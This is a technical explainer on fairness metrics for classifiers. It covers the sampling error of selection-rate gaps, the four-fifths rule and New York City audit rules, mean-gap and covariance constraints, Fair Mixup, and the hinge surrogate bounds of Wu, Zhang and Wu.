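
| People in group 0 / group 1 | Largest standard error |
|---|---|
| 100 / 100 | 0.071 |
| 500 / 500 | 0.032 |
| 900 / 100 | 0.053 |
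| 5,000 / 5,000 | 0.010 |

Most of the sampling error in the gap comes from the smaller group. Yao and colleagues' version of the Bank Marketing data has 39,210 clients in one age group and 1,978 in the other. They kept a quarter of the data for testing, so the test set has about 495 people from the smaller group, and the gap has a standard error of up to 0.023. If the same test set had been split evenly between the two groups, the maximum would have been about 0.010.

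At low selection rates the standard error is smaller, but so are the gaps, and the ratio of selection rates becomes very unstable. With 100 people per group and a threshold of 2, the bank would expect to approve about seven people from group 0 and two from group 1, a ratio of 0.29. One more approval in group 1 would raise the ratio to 0.43 but change the difference by only 0.01.

Taking the absolute value of the measured gap biases it upward. Suppose a bank decides each application by tossing a fair coin, and an auditor looks at two applicants from each group. The two approval rates are equal with probability 3/8, differ by 0.5 with probability 1/2, and differ by 1 with probability 1/8. The signed gap averages zero, which is the true gap, but the absolute gap averages 0.375.

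The same bias occurs in larger samples whenever the signed estimate can fall on either side of zero, because positive and negative errors no longer cancel. If both true rates are one half and the auditor samples 100 people per group, the reported gap averages about 0.056, and about 14% of such audits would report a gap above 0.1 even though the bank has none. A true gap of 0.05 would be reported as about 0.07 on average. The bias almost disappears once the true gap is several standard errors from zero, as it is at 0.2. An auditor can avoid the bias by reporting the signed gap with its standard error.

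### What the rules count

The best-known legal test of selection rates is the four-fifths rule, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. If an employer selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group, the agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. The rule uses the indicator as its transformation, but compares groups by a ratio rather than a difference. The guidelines make allowance for small samples, where chance alone can produce a low ratio. If two groups have 100 applicants each and every applicant has an independent 10% chance of selection, the ratio of the lower observed rate to the higher will be below 0.8 more than half the time.

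The rule lost official support on 9 June 2026, when the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal opinions to the US government, concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. In announcing the opinion, the Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race, since an employer could be liable for unequal outcomes whatever its likely intent. The opinion does not amend the statute. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that people can still bring private or state-law claims of disparate impact, which challenge practices that harm one group more than another and do not require proof of intent.

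The EEOC also plans to rescind the guidelines. The National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, that would still allow other agencies to apply them. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. No report of a final rule had appeared by early December. Even before 2026, the guidelines did not bind employers as a statute does, because the EEOC can issue binding regulations under Title VII only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting.

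As Narla points out, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which governs discrimination in US lending, never adopted the four-fifths rule, so researchers who apply its 0.8 limit to loans are following a convention.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Many of these tools only score candidates and leave the selection to the employer, so an auditor has no selection rate to compute. The city's 2022 draft rules reportedly compared average scores instead. The final 2023 rule takes the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample and, again, divides it by the highest share of any group.

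In the introduction's example, the bank's eight applicants have average scores of 0.5 in group 0 and 0.4 in group 1, a ratio of 0.8. The median of all eight scores is 0.5, and half of each group is above it, so the final rule gives a ratio of 1 instead. The ratio of averages also depends on where the scale starts, so adding 1 to every score raises it from 0.8 to 0.93. Any change of scale that preserves the order of the scores leaves the same people above the median, so the median rule still gives a ratio of 1.

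However, few employers hire half of their applicants. In the normal example with groups of equal size, the median of the pooled scores is 0.25, so an auditor following the final rule would report a ratio of 0.67. An employer that interviews only candidates with scores above 2 would have a ratio of 0.34. With the median, the auditor doesn't need to know the employer's threshold, but the reported ratio describes the employer's decisions only if that threshold is near the median.

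### How much must an auditor see?

In late November 2026, Goyal, Cen and Ho listed New York City's law among several behind growing momentum for compulsory audits in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They then tested whether an auditor needs more queries to the model, more computing power, or access to the model's inner workings to estimate a gap.

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data with five features, one of them the sensitive attribute. They define the gap as the difference in average predictions between groups, which is the selection-rate gap if the predictions are yes-or-no decisions and the mean gap if they are probabilities. To produce a wide range of gaps, they rewarded large gaps when training some classifiers and penalised them when training others. The auditor was a neural network that received between 4 and 100 queries, half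 from each group, with the classifier's responses, and estimated the classifier's gap. They trained it on 1,155 of the classifiers and tested it on 253 others, using a separate sample of 10,000 points to determine each classifier's true gap.

| What the auditor gains | Reduction in average error |
|---|---|
| More queries (with 10,000 or more parameters) | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| A larger network | 0.02 to 0.10 |
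| Access to raw scores and hidden layers | 0.01 to 0.03 |

These results fit the variance bound. A gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so internal access mostly provides information the outputs already show, and the number of queries limits precision. With 100 queries, 50 per group, simple counting has a standard error of up to 0.1. The neural network could improve on counting because it had learned from more than a thousand similar models with known gaps, which an auditor of a real bank would not have.

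Estimating the gap from outputs also assumes that the outputs are genuine. In a companion experiment with 1,500 small classifiers, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no predictions detected the substitutions no better than chance, however many queries they made. Access to raw scores and hidden layers improved detection. An auditor who sees only decisions can therefore estimate the gap precisely without being able to tell whether those decisions are genuine.

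The data can be misleading even when everyone is honest. Sariola and colleagues (2026, cited by Narla) resampled hiring data so that the groups had equal base rates. The usual measures then suggested parity, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10 percentage points.

### What happened when one tool adjusted the thresholds

Narla's main experiment tested a common remedy, ThresholdOptimizer from the open-source library Fairlearn, which takes a finished model and chooses a separate threshold for each group so that selection rates match. Narla applied it to up to three types of model in each of eight evaluations, giving 21 combinations of model and evaluation. The evaluations included criminal justice, income, bar passage, two kinds of lending, healthcare and school performance. Two of the eight use the same law-school data, so there are seven independent data sources.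 With more than two groups, the gap is the largest difference in selection rates between any two.

The tool reduced the gap in 9 of the 14 combinations that started with a gap above 0.2, but increased it in 3 of the 4 that started below 0.05. Narla concludes that engineers should measure the gap before trying to correct it, since a correction can create a disparity where there was hardly any.

The failures among the large gaps came mostly from how the gaps were measured. The COMPAS test set had 1,235 people, including seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. The selection rate for one person can only be 0 or 1, so a group of one often has the highest or lowest rate. Four of the six COMPAS gaps, counting those before and after the adjustment, are multiples of one seventh (0.857, 0.571 and, twice, 0.714). A group of seven produces such gaps when the rate at the other extreme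 is 0 or 1. Leaving out groups with fewer than 30 people in the test set changed the results for both COMPAS and the census income data.

| Data and model | Gap before and after, all groups | Gap before and after, groups of 30 or more |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.545 → 0.714 | 0.385 → 0.187 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 0.568 → 0.714 | 0.202 → 0.163 |
| COMPAS, gradient boosting | 0.857 → 0.571 | 0.361 → 0.200 |
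| Census income, logistic regression | 0.301 → 0.348 | 0.301 → 0.114 |
| Census income, random forest | 0.290 → 0.193 | 0.276 → 0.177 |
| Census income, gradient boosting | 0.302 → 0.373 | 0.302 → 0.078 |

Four apparent failures became improvements, raising the count from 9 to 13 of 14. But an auditor who leaves out small groups learns nothing about how the model treats people in them.

The remaining failure was a random forest predicting school performance, where the gap rose from 0.235 to 0.363. Narla had chosen the thresholds on the records used to train the model. A random forest fits its training records almost perfectly, so its scores on them are a poor guide to its scores for new people. With thresholds chosen on separate records, the gap fell to 0.007. The school data are also small, with only 395 records. If a fifth of them were used for testing, as with the COMPAS data, the standard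 error of the gap could be as large as 0.11 even with equal numbers of boys and girls.

The evidence that the tool harms nearly fair models is weaker than it appears from the count of three in four. One of the three increases was from 0.018 to 0.019. The other two came from the farm-loan data, where the groups are types of business. A gap of 0.005 is already close to zero, so nearly any change to the thresholds will make it larger.

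Large reductions in the gap sometimes came with large losses in accuracy. On the law-school data, three models cut the gap by 96 to 97%. Gradient boosting lost 15.9 percentage points of accuracy and logistic regression lost 14.8, but the random forest lost only 1. As with the lending models, these losses include the effect of switching to balanced accuracy.

Nine of the 21 adjusted models still had gaps above 0.1 when measured over all groups. One was the random forest on census income, even though its gap had fallen by a third.

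## What does a gap in average scores show about fairness?

An engineer who does not yet know where the threshold will be can compare the groups' average scores instead. The difference between these averages, called the mean gap, is the φ-fairness level for φ(w) = w, so each person's score is used unchanged. For the bank in the introduction, the averages are 0.5 and 0.4, so the mean gap is 0.1.

### Why it is easy to train with

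A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, so a group's average score depends only on its average features. If θ is the list of weights and m₀ and m₁ are the groups' average features,

signed mean gap = θ · (m₀ − m₁).

Any constant added to every score cancels.

Suppose a bank's model computes a score as a weighted sum of income, in tens of thousands of dollars, and years in the current job. Group 0 averages 5 for income and 4 for years in the job, while group 1 averages 4 and 6. With weights w₁ and w₂, the signed mean gap is w₁ − 2w₂. Keeping it between −0.1 and 0.1 adds two linear inequalities to the training problem, which standard methods handle easily. With weights of 2 and 1, both groups have an average score of 14, so the mean gap is zero.

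Selection rates are much harder to work with. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015) point out in *Fairness Constraints* that the ratio of selection rates is not a convex function of the weights, so an optimiser can get stuck at a poor solution. The ratio also stays constant when a change in the weights moves no one across the threshold, which gives the optimiser no direction to follow.

The mean gap can also be easier to estimate, because scores usually vary less than yes-or-no decisions. With 100 people per group and the score variances from the bank example, the mean gap has a standard error of 0.034, compared with 0.071 for the selection-rate gap if the bank approves half of each group.

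### The covariance constraint

Zafar and colleagues arrived at the mean gap by another route. They limited the covariance between S and a person's signed distance from the decision boundary, for which they used the linear score itself. To see that this is the same constraint, let q be the share of people in group 1, and let μ₀ and μ₁ be the groups' average scores. Since S is 0 for everyone in group 0, the average of S·f(x) is qμ₁. The average of S is q, and the average score is (1 − q)μ₀ + qμ₁. Therefore

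Cov(S, f(x)) = qμ₁ − q[(1 − q)μ₀ + qμ₁] = q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀).

The covariance is proportional to the signed mean gap. In the bank's data, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.025.

An engineer can either find the most accurate model whose covariance stays below a cap, or find the model with the smallest covariance among those whose training loss exceeds the minimum by no more than a set percentage. The second version reflects the idea in US law that an employer may justify some disparity by business necessity. In both versions, the finished model makes decisions without using S.

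On the Adult and Bank Marketing data, tighter caps on the covariance brought the ratio of selection rates closer to 1, and models with zero covariance had equal selection rates on the training data. Zafar and colleagues acknowledged that they had observed this relationship but not derived it. Equal selection rates don't guarantee a covariance close to zero, although Zafar and colleagues remarked that they do when the training set is large enough. At a threshold of 0.5, for example, the bank approves half of each group, but the covariance is −0.025. Copying each applicant a thousand times would enlarge the dataset without changing either figure.

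### The average over thresholds

When scores lie between 0 and 1, the threshold identity turns the signed mean gap into a plain average of approval-rate differences:

μ₀ − μ₁ = ∫ (G₀(t) − G₁(t)) dt, with t running from 0 to 1,

where G₀(t) and G₁(t) are the approval rates at threshold t. Taking absolute values before integrating prevents positive and negative differences from cancelling, so the result can only stay the same or grow:

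|μ₀ − μ₁| ≤ ∫ |G₀(t) − G₁(t)| dt.

The right-hand side is the averaged threshold gap. The two sides are equal when one group's approval rate is at least as high as the other's at every threshold, so that the difference never changes sign. This holds for the bank, where both sides are 0.1.

*Fair Mixup* (Chuang and Mroueh, 2021) gives an example in which two groups have the same average score but very different score distributions. In group 0, 60% of people score 1 and 40% score 0, while everyone in group 1 scores 0.6.

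| Thresholds | Group 0 above | Group 1 above | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.6 | 60% | 100% | −0.4 |
| 0.6 to 1 | 60% | 0% | +0.6 |

Both groups average 0.6, so the mean gap is 0. The averaged threshold gap is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.48.

Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023) prove the inequality in *Retiring ΔDP* and add that the selection-rate gap always equals the mean gap at some threshold. At a threshold of 0, everyone is approved, so the selection-rate gap is 0. At some other threshold, it must be at least as large as its average across thresholds, which is at least the mean gap. They argue that it must therefore equal the mean gap somewhere between these two thresholds.

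The last step assumes that the selection-rate gap changes continuously with the threshold, and it can fail when many people share a score. If everyone in group 0 scores 0.4 and everyone in group 1 scores 0.6, the mean gap is 0.2, but the selection-rate gap is 1 at thresholds between the two scores and 0 elsewhere. The claim also fails for the bank's eight applicants, whose mean gap is 0.1 but whose selection-rate gap is either 0 or 0.25 at every threshold. The claim is nearly true in a large dataset with few tied scores, because the gap then changes in small steps. With 1,000 people in each group and no ties, each step is 0.001.

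Whether or not scores are tied, some threshold has a selection-rate gap at least as large as the mean gap. An auditor who finds a mean gap of 0.2 therefore knows that a lender could pick a threshold with a selection-rate gap of at least 0.2, but doesn't know which threshold. If the selection-rate gap is below 0.05 at every threshold, the mean gap is also below 0.05.

Both statements depend on the scale having a length of 1. In the previous section's normal example, the mean gap is 0.5, yet the selection-rate gap never exceeds 0.2. The scale there is longer than 1, so the mean gap is the total of the selection-rate gaps across thresholds rather than their average. Covariance constraints on log-odds have the same problem.

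### Equal averages, unequal decisions

None of this limits the gap in approval rates at the threshold a bank uses. In example A, the mean gap was zero, but the bank approved 75% of one group and 25% of the other. The difference can be even larger. Suppose 97 people in group 0 score 0.505 and three score 0.005, while all 100 people in group 1 score 0.49. Both groups average 0.49, but at a threshold of 0.5 the bank approves 97% of group 0 and nobody in group 1.

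Olfat and Aswani (2017), in *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines*, derived the mean constraint by replacing each yes-or-no decision with a straight-line bound. For scores between −M and M, the bounds imply that one group's approval rate exceeds the other's by at most

1 + (signed mean gap)/M,

with the signed gap taken in the same direction. When the mean gap is zero, the limit is 1, which every model satisfies. Olfat and Aswani call the constraint "fairly weak" and add a second one on the spread of scores.

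This weakness is likely to matter in training, because training favours changes that close the mean gap with the smallest increase in loss. It can raise the scores of people in the disadvantaged group who would be approved anyway, or lower the scores of people in the other group who would be rejected anyway, without changing any decisions. When Han and colleagues penalised the mean gap between men and women on the Adult data, that gap fell from 0.259 to 0.013, but the selection-rate gap fell only from 0.218 to 0.156.

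### When averages are enough

The mean gap is much more informative when the two score distributions differ only by a shift. If every score in group 0 is δ higher than its counterpart in group 1, the mean gap is δ, so a mean gap of zero implies that the distributions are identical. The selection-rate gap at a threshold is then the share of one group whose scores lie in an interval of length δ, which is at most δ times the highest density of scores.

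For normal distributions with standard deviation σ, this gives a limit of about 0.4δ/σ. In the previous section's example, where δ is 0.5 and σ is 1, the limit is 0.2 and the largest gap in selection rates is 0.197. The limit is only useful if scores are spread out. If everyone in one group scores 0.49 and everyone in the other scores 0.51, the distributions also have the same shape and the mean gap is only 0.02, but a threshold of 0.5 selects everyone in the second group and no one in the first. Engineers should therefore plot both distributions before relying on the averages.

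The mean gap also has a direct meaning when the score is what a person is charged or offered, such as an insurance premium, an interest rate or a salary. If an insurer charges one group an average of $520 and the other $500, the $20 gap is how much more the first group pays on average, and no threshold is involved. Groups with equal averages can still have different spreads, for example if one group's premiums are all $500 and the other's are split evenly between $200 and $800.

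### Predicting amounts

Calders, Karim and colleagues (2013) applied such constraints to linear regression, which predicts an amount instead of a yes or no. They described their study as the first to control the effect of an attribute such as gender on linear regression models. They considered two constraints, one on average predictions and one on average residuals (actual values minus predicted values).

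Equal average predictions and equal average residuals are compatible only if the groups' actual averages are equal. Suppose past salaries average $50,000 for men and $45,000 for women. Equal average predictions remove this $5,000 difference. A group's average residual is its average salary minus its average prediction, so equal average residuals require average predictions that are $5,000 apart. Ordinary least squares already gives equal average residuals on its training data if the group attribute S is among the features, because it makes the average residual zero in each group.

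Part of a pay difference may have an accepted explanation, such as hours worked. To separate out that part, Calders and colleagues used propensity modelling, which estimates how likely a person is to belong to each group given their explanatory characteristics. An employer can then compare men and women with similar propensities. Someone has to decide which characteristics count as legitimate explanations, because the data can't show this.

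The arithmetic of residuals also applies to predicted probabilities. If a bank's scores are calibrated within each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 repay, then each group's average score equals its base rate. In the mortgage example from the introduction, 33% of experienced workers and 10% of young workers repay on time, so any calibrated model has a mean gap of 0.23. Closing the gap would mean overestimating repayment among young workers, underestimating it among experienced ones, or both. For a calibrated model, the mean gap measures the difference between the groups' recorded repayment rates, not how well the model ranks people within each group.

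Later work on regression replaced the covariance with a correlation. Komiyama, Takeda and colleagues, in *Nonconvex Optimization for Regression with Fairness Constraints*, measure unfairness by the correlation between the prediction and the sensitive attribute. For two groups, dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives

correlation = √(q(1 − q)) × (μ₁ − μ₀) / (standard deviation of all scores).

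In the bank's data, the correlation between score and group membership is about −0.2. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the correlation unchanged, which solves the problem of scale, but the constraint is no longer convex. The correlation is zero whenever the mean gap is zero, so it misses the same differences that the mean gap misses. *Nonconvex Optimization* extends the measure to several sensitive attributes with the coefficient of determination, the share of the variation in predictions that those attributes explain.

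*Achieving fairness with a simple ridge penalty* compares this approach and Zafar and colleagues' models with an alternative based on ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients towards zero. On six datasets, the alternative predicted more accurately at the same level of fairness. The study also identified a source of bias in Komiyama and colleagues' original experiments.

### Scores as chances

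Kim and colleagues credit the mean gap to Chuang and Mroueh and to *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018). The formula in the 2018 paper is for yes-or-no classifiers, so it measures a selection-rate gap. To get something they could optimise, Madras and colleagues let the classifier output any number between 0 and 1 and treated it as the probability of a positive decision, which turned the formula into a mean gap. Under that interpretation, as with the random approvals described in the introduction, the mean gap is the gap in expected approval rates. For a bank with a fixed cut-off, it is only a proxy for the gap in approval rates.

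Their method is for an organisation that prepares data for others to use. An encoder converts each person's data into a new set of numbers, and an adversary, a second model, tries to tell from those numbers which group the person belongs to. If h is the adversary's output, its objective for demographic parity works out to

E[h | S=1] − E[h | S=0],

the signed mean gap of the adversary's own output. Anyone who later builds a classifier on the encoded data could have used that classifier as the adversary, reversing its output if necessary. The best possible adversary therefore has a gap at least as large as that of any such classifier, and an encoder that keeps the best adversary's gap small limits them all. In practice training finds a good adversary and not necessarily the best one, which weakens the guarantee.

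In their 2018 experiments on the Health data, Madras and colleagues trained classifiers for ten new tasks on the encoded data. The equalized-odds version of the method had the smallest gap of five methods on seven of the tasks.

### Fair Mixup

A model can have a small mean gap on its training data and a larger one on new people. Chuang and Mroueh designed Fair Mixup to reduce this problem. It builds on mixup, which creates artificial training examples by blending real ones. Fair Mixup pairs a person from group 0 with a person from group 1 and gradually changes the features of the first into those of the second. Let m(t) be the average score over all such pairs when the change is a fraction t complete. Then m(0) is group 0's average score and m(1) is group 1's, so the mean gap is |m(0) − m(1)|.

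The method penalises all movement along the way:

R = ∫ |m′(t)| dt, with t running from 0 to 1.

If the average starts at 0.5, rises to 0.6 halfway and returns to 0.5, the mean gap is 0 but R is 0.2. R is never smaller than the mean gap, so a low penalty also means a low mean gap. To save computation, the training procedure picks a single value of t for each batch of data and penalises the slope at that value.

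With a linear score, m(t) is a straight line and R equals the mean gap, so Fair Mixup differs from penalising the mean gap only for non-linear models. Chuang and Mroueh also analysed models that are linear in a fixed set of transformed features. In these models, penalising the squared mean gap penalises weight along the one direction in which the groups' average features differ, whereas a squared version of R penalises weight along every direction in which the average features move along the path.

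The experiments compared Fair Mixup with a direct penalty on the mean gap and with adversarial training. The models predicted income on the Adult dataset, labeled faces as attractive, smiling or wavy-haired in CelebA, a collection of over 200,000 celebrity photographs, and detected toxicity in 22,835 online comments that mention Black or Asian identity. At comparable levels of average precision, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, Fair Mixup had the smallest mean gap on the test data in all three settings. The direct penalty did better on Adult's training data, which supports the claim that Fair Mixup's advantage is in how well it generalizes to new people.

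Chuang and Mroueh included the example with scores of 0, 0.6 and 1 to show that equal averages can hide unequal decisions. As a check, they averaged the selection-rate gap on Adult over nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. For their example, this average is about 0.47, although the paper gives 0.5. On Adult, Fair Mixup still offered the best trade-off for demographic parity and was about as good as the direct penalty for equalized odds.

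Fair Mixup's blended people can have impossible attributes, such as being 40% married. A variant that blends the network's internal representations instead of the raw features did even better on CelebA. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024), which re-examines Fair Mixup, notes that the blended people belong to neither group. The paper uses multicalibration, which requires predicted probabilities to be accurate within many overlapping groups, a property the mean gap does not test.

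### Use since 2025

The mean gap is still used, though more often alongside other measures. In *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint*, Tierny, Charpentier and Hu (2025) study how a parity requirement changes the coefficients of a linear model. They divide the model's unfairness into one part that comes from differences in the groups' average predictions and another from differences in variances and correlations. A constraint on the mean gap can remove only the first part.

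Khatti and colleagues argue against relying on the covariance constraint at all. Linear scores have no upper or lower limit, so a few extreme ones can offset many small differences near the threshold. Capping the covariance therefore does not usefully limit the gap in decisions. In the auditing experiments by Goyal, Cen and Ho, by contrast, the auditor had to estimate the difference in average predictions. Comparing such audits requires knowing whether the auditor averaged probabilities or yes-or-no outputs.

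## Why is the yes-or-no decision replaced by a hinge function in training?

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. At each step, the optimiser calculates the gradient, which measures how a tiny change in each weight would affect the quantity it has to reduce. The gradient of the selection-rate gap, like that of the ratio of selection rates, is almost always zero, because a tiny change in the weights usually moves nobody across the threshold. When someone in a group of 100 does cross, the gap jumps by 0.01.

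More data makes the jumps smaller, but a limit on the gap is still not a convex constraint. A constraint is convex if averaging the weights of any two models that satisfy it always gives another model that satisfies it. When the loss and the constraints are all convex, a solution that no small step can improve is also the best solution overall. In the earlier example with two normal distributions, raising the threshold has the same effect as subtracting a constant from every score. The gap is 0.017 at a threshold of −2 and 0.044 at a threshold of 2, so both models satisfy a limit of 0.05. Their average has a threshold of 0 and a gap of 0.19, which exceeds the limit.

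Researchers still work around both problems. In *Online augmented plug-in inference for multi-group fair prediction*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) penalise differences in mean scores instead, and warn that reducing the penalty may not reduce the gap in decisions. In *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026) add a final layer to a neural network that replaces its predictions with the closest ones that meet a fairness limit. To keep the limit convex, they apply it to average predictions, so the guarantee covers the averages but not the decisions.

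### A function borrowed from the classification loss

Accuracy has the same problem, since the number of errors also changes in jumps. Suppose Y is 1 for applicants who repay and −1 for those who do not. A decision is then wrong when Y and the score f(x) have opposite signs. Support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, replace the count of errors with the hinge loss, max(1 − Y·f(x), 0). The hinge loss is convex and never smaller than the error it replaces, which is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one.

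Minimising the hinge loss still leads to the right decisions. Take an applicant who repays with probability 0.7. For a score w between −1 and 1, the expected hinge loss is

0.7(1 − w) + 0.3(1 + w) = 1 − 0.4w,

which is lowest at w = 1. It is higher for every score outside that range, so the best score is 1 and the bank approves. With a repayment probability of 0.3, the best score would be −1. The best score is positive exactly when repayment is more likely than not, which is the rule with the fewest errors. Statisticians call this property Fisher consistency.

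A fairness constraint needs a replacement for the approval itself, which is 1 if w > 0 and 0 otherwise. The usual choice is

h(w) = max(1 + w, 0),

which is convex and never below the indicator. Kim, Ohn and colleagues (2022), in *SLIDE*, attribute its popularity to this tight upper bound, and ask whether the advantages of the hinge in measuring accuracy carry over to fairness.

### The hinge gap and the hinge sum

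Researchers have built two different measures from h, and the guarantees of one do not apply to the other.

The hinge gap is the absolute difference between the groups' averages of h(f(x)). Each average is convex and at least as large as the group's approval rate, but the hinge gap is not convex and can be smaller than the selection-rate gap. To show the first point, suppose each group has one applicant. One model gives them scores of −1 and −3, and another gives both a score of 1. Both models have a hinge gap of 0, but averaging the models' scores gives 0 and −1, which has a hinge gap of 1. Example A shows the second point, with a hinge gap of 0.125 and a selection-rate gap of 0.5.

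Yao and colleagues express the discrepancy as a difference between two average errors. For the hinge, a person's error is h(w) minus the indicator, which equals w for a positive score, 1 + w for a score between −1 and 0, and zero below that. In example A, the average error is 0.375 in group 0 and 0.75 in group 1. This difference of 0.375 is why the gap between the groups is 0.5 in decisions but only 0.125 under the hinge. Half of group 1's total error comes from the one person with a score of 1.5. Since the error grows without limit as the score rises, a few very high scores can make a large gap in decisions look small.

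The hinge sum starts by rewriting the difference in approval rates. If q₀ and q₁ are the approval rates, then q₀ is 1 minus group 0's rejection rate, so

q₁ − q₀ = (approval rate in group 1) + (rejection rate in group 0) − 1.

Now both rates have a plus sign. Replacing approvals with h(w) and rejections with h(−w) = max(1 − w, 0) can only increase the total, so q₁ − q₀ is at most

B₁ = E[h(f(x)) | S=1] + E[h(−f(x)) | S=0] − 1.

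For a linear model, B₁ is convex in the weights. Swapping the groups gives B₀, an upper bound on q₀ − q₁.

In example A, the average of h(f(x)) is 1.125 in group 0 and 1 in group 1, and the average of h(−f(x)) is 1 in group 0 and 1.125 in group 1.

| Measure | Value in example A | Difference in approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge gap | 0.125 | 0.5 (absolute) |
| Hinge sum B₀ | 1.25 | 0.5 (group 0 minus group 1) |
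| Hinge sum B₁ | 1 | −0.5 (group 1 minus group 0) |

Both sums are valid bounds, but neither is informative, because two approval rates can never differ by more than 1.

The constructions also behave differently as penalties. Bendekgey and Sudderth, in *Scalable and Stable Surrogates for Flexible Classifiers with Fairness Constraints* (2021), studied adding a signed difference of surrogate averages to the loss. If the surrogate rises without limit, as h does, the optimiser may be able to lower the penalty indefinitely by inflating scores in the disadvantaged group. If the penalty has enough weight, this can outweigh any loss of accuracy, and the training problem has no minimum. They observed this on the COMPAS data with max(w, 0), which rises at the same rate as the hinge. The hinge sum cannot fall below −1, which prevents this failure.

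However, Bendekgey and Sudderth report in their *Supplement* that training on Adult took longer with the hinge sum than with a smooth alternative, and that the number of steps varied more between splits of the data. Across their comparisons, training with functions that have corners took about ten times as many steps.

### Why two hinge sums cannot certify a small gap

A limit on the selection-rate gap has to hold in both directions, so a certificate needs both B₀ and B₁ to be small. But they can't both be. For any score w,

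h(w) + h(−w) ≥ (1 + w) + (1 − w) = 2.

Adding the two hinge sums puts h(w) + h(−w) inside each group's average, and therefore

B₀ + B₁ ≥ 2 + 2 − 2 = 2.

At least one of the bounds is always 1 or more, so together they can never certify a gap below 1, even for a model that gives every applicant the same score.

An engineer can limit bias in only one direction. Zhang, Wu and Wu criticised an earlier method by Goh and colleagues for doing this, because it does not prevent bias in the opposite direction. Bendekgey and Sudderth do it deliberately. If an unconstrained model favours group 0, they penalise only bias towards group 0.

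Even in one direction, a certificate demands a lot. Since h(w) is at least 1 + w and h(−w) is at least 1 − w,

B₀ ≥ 1 + μ₀ − μ₁,

where μ₀ and μ₁ are the groups' average scores. To certify that group 0's approval rate is at most 5 percentage points higher, B₀ must be no more than 0.05, and group 1's average score must then be at least 0.95 higher than group 0's. When all scores lie between −1 and 1, the two sides of the inequality are equal and the hinge sum is just the mean gap plus 1, the same weak bound that Olfat and Aswani obtained from straight lines.

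Bendekgey and Sudderth use the sum as a penalty to guide training instead of setting such a limit. They increase the penalty's weight step by step and judge fairness by measuring the gap in actual decisions, continuing until that gap is small enough.

### The framework of Wu, Zhang and Wu

*Fairness-aware Classification* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2019) and *On Convexity and Bounds of Fairness-aware Classification* (Wu, Zhang and Wu, 2019), both by the same three researchers, try to connect hinge constraints to actual decisions. Both respond to methods that constrain average scores. With those methods, an engineer who wants a particular selection-rate gap can only try different limits and check the gap each one produces.

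Before adding a constraint, we can check whether one is needed by finding the largest possible gap. The gap q₁ − q₀ reaches its maximum, R, when the classifier approves everyone whose features make them at least as likely to belong to group 1 as a random applicant is. Reversing all its decisions gives the minimum, −R. If R is below the permitted gap, every classifier that uses those features is fair enough on that data, so no constraint is needed.

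They illustrate this with 100 men and 100 women applying to a university that records only whether their grades are high or low. Of these applicants, 51 men and 48 women have high grades. Admitting everyone with high grades produces a gap of 0.03 in favor of men, admitting everyone with low grades produces a gap of 0.03 in favor of women, and admitting everyone or no one produces no gap. R is therefore 0.03, and any rule based on grades meets a limit of 0.05.

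The criterion is much harder to meet when records are detailed. If every applicant has a unique combination of features, some classifier approves everyone in one group and no one in the other, so R is 1.

When the criterion fails, they add two constraints to training. A convex surrogate limits q₁ − q₀ from above and a concave one limits it from below, which keeps the problem convex. For the hinge, the concave surrogate is min(w, 1). Substituting it into the formula gives −B₀, so the constraints are B₁ ≤ c₁ and B₀ ≤ c₂ for some limits c₁ and c₂.

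### From the surrogate to the true gap

Their theorem relates two distances. One is how far the true signed gap is above its minimum, −R, and the other is how far the surrogate is above its own minimum. For a suitable convex surrogate it has the form

ψ(q₁ − q₀ + R) ≤ surrogate − smallest possible surrogate,

where ψ depends on the surrogate. For the hinge, ψ(μ) = μ, so the true gap can never be further above its minimum than the hinge sum is above its own.

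The proof works separately for each combination of features. Suppose half of all applicants are in group 1, but 60% of applicants with certain features are. These people are over-represented in group 1 by a factor a = 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and under-represented in group 0 by a factor b = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Approving them contributes a − 1 = 0.2 to the average that makes up q₁ − q₀, and rejecting them contributes b − 1 = −0.2. Their contribution to the hinge sum is

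1.2·h(w) + 0.8·h(−w) − 1,

which equals 1 + 0.4w for scores between −1 and 1 and has a minimum of 0.6 at w = −1. If the model approves these applicants, the true gap's contribution is 0.4 above its minimum. The score is then positive, so the hinge contribution is more than 1 and thus also at least 0.4 above its minimum. If the model rejects them, the true contribution is at its minimum and there is nothing to prove. Averaging over everyone gives the theorem for the hinge.

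To turn this into a usable bound, we need the smallest possible hinge sum. For each combination of features it is 2·min(a, b) − 1, compared with min(a, b) − 1 for the true gap. On average the minimum is therefore 1 − 2R, and the theorem becomes

q₁ − q₀ ≤ B₁ − (1 − R).

This improves on the plain bound B₁ by 1 − R, and the same improvement applies to B₀. To guarantee a gap of at most τ in both directions, an engineer should require B₁ and B₀ each to be no more than τ + 1 − R. (The 2019 conference paper prints the second limit with two signs reversed, but this version follows from its theorem.)

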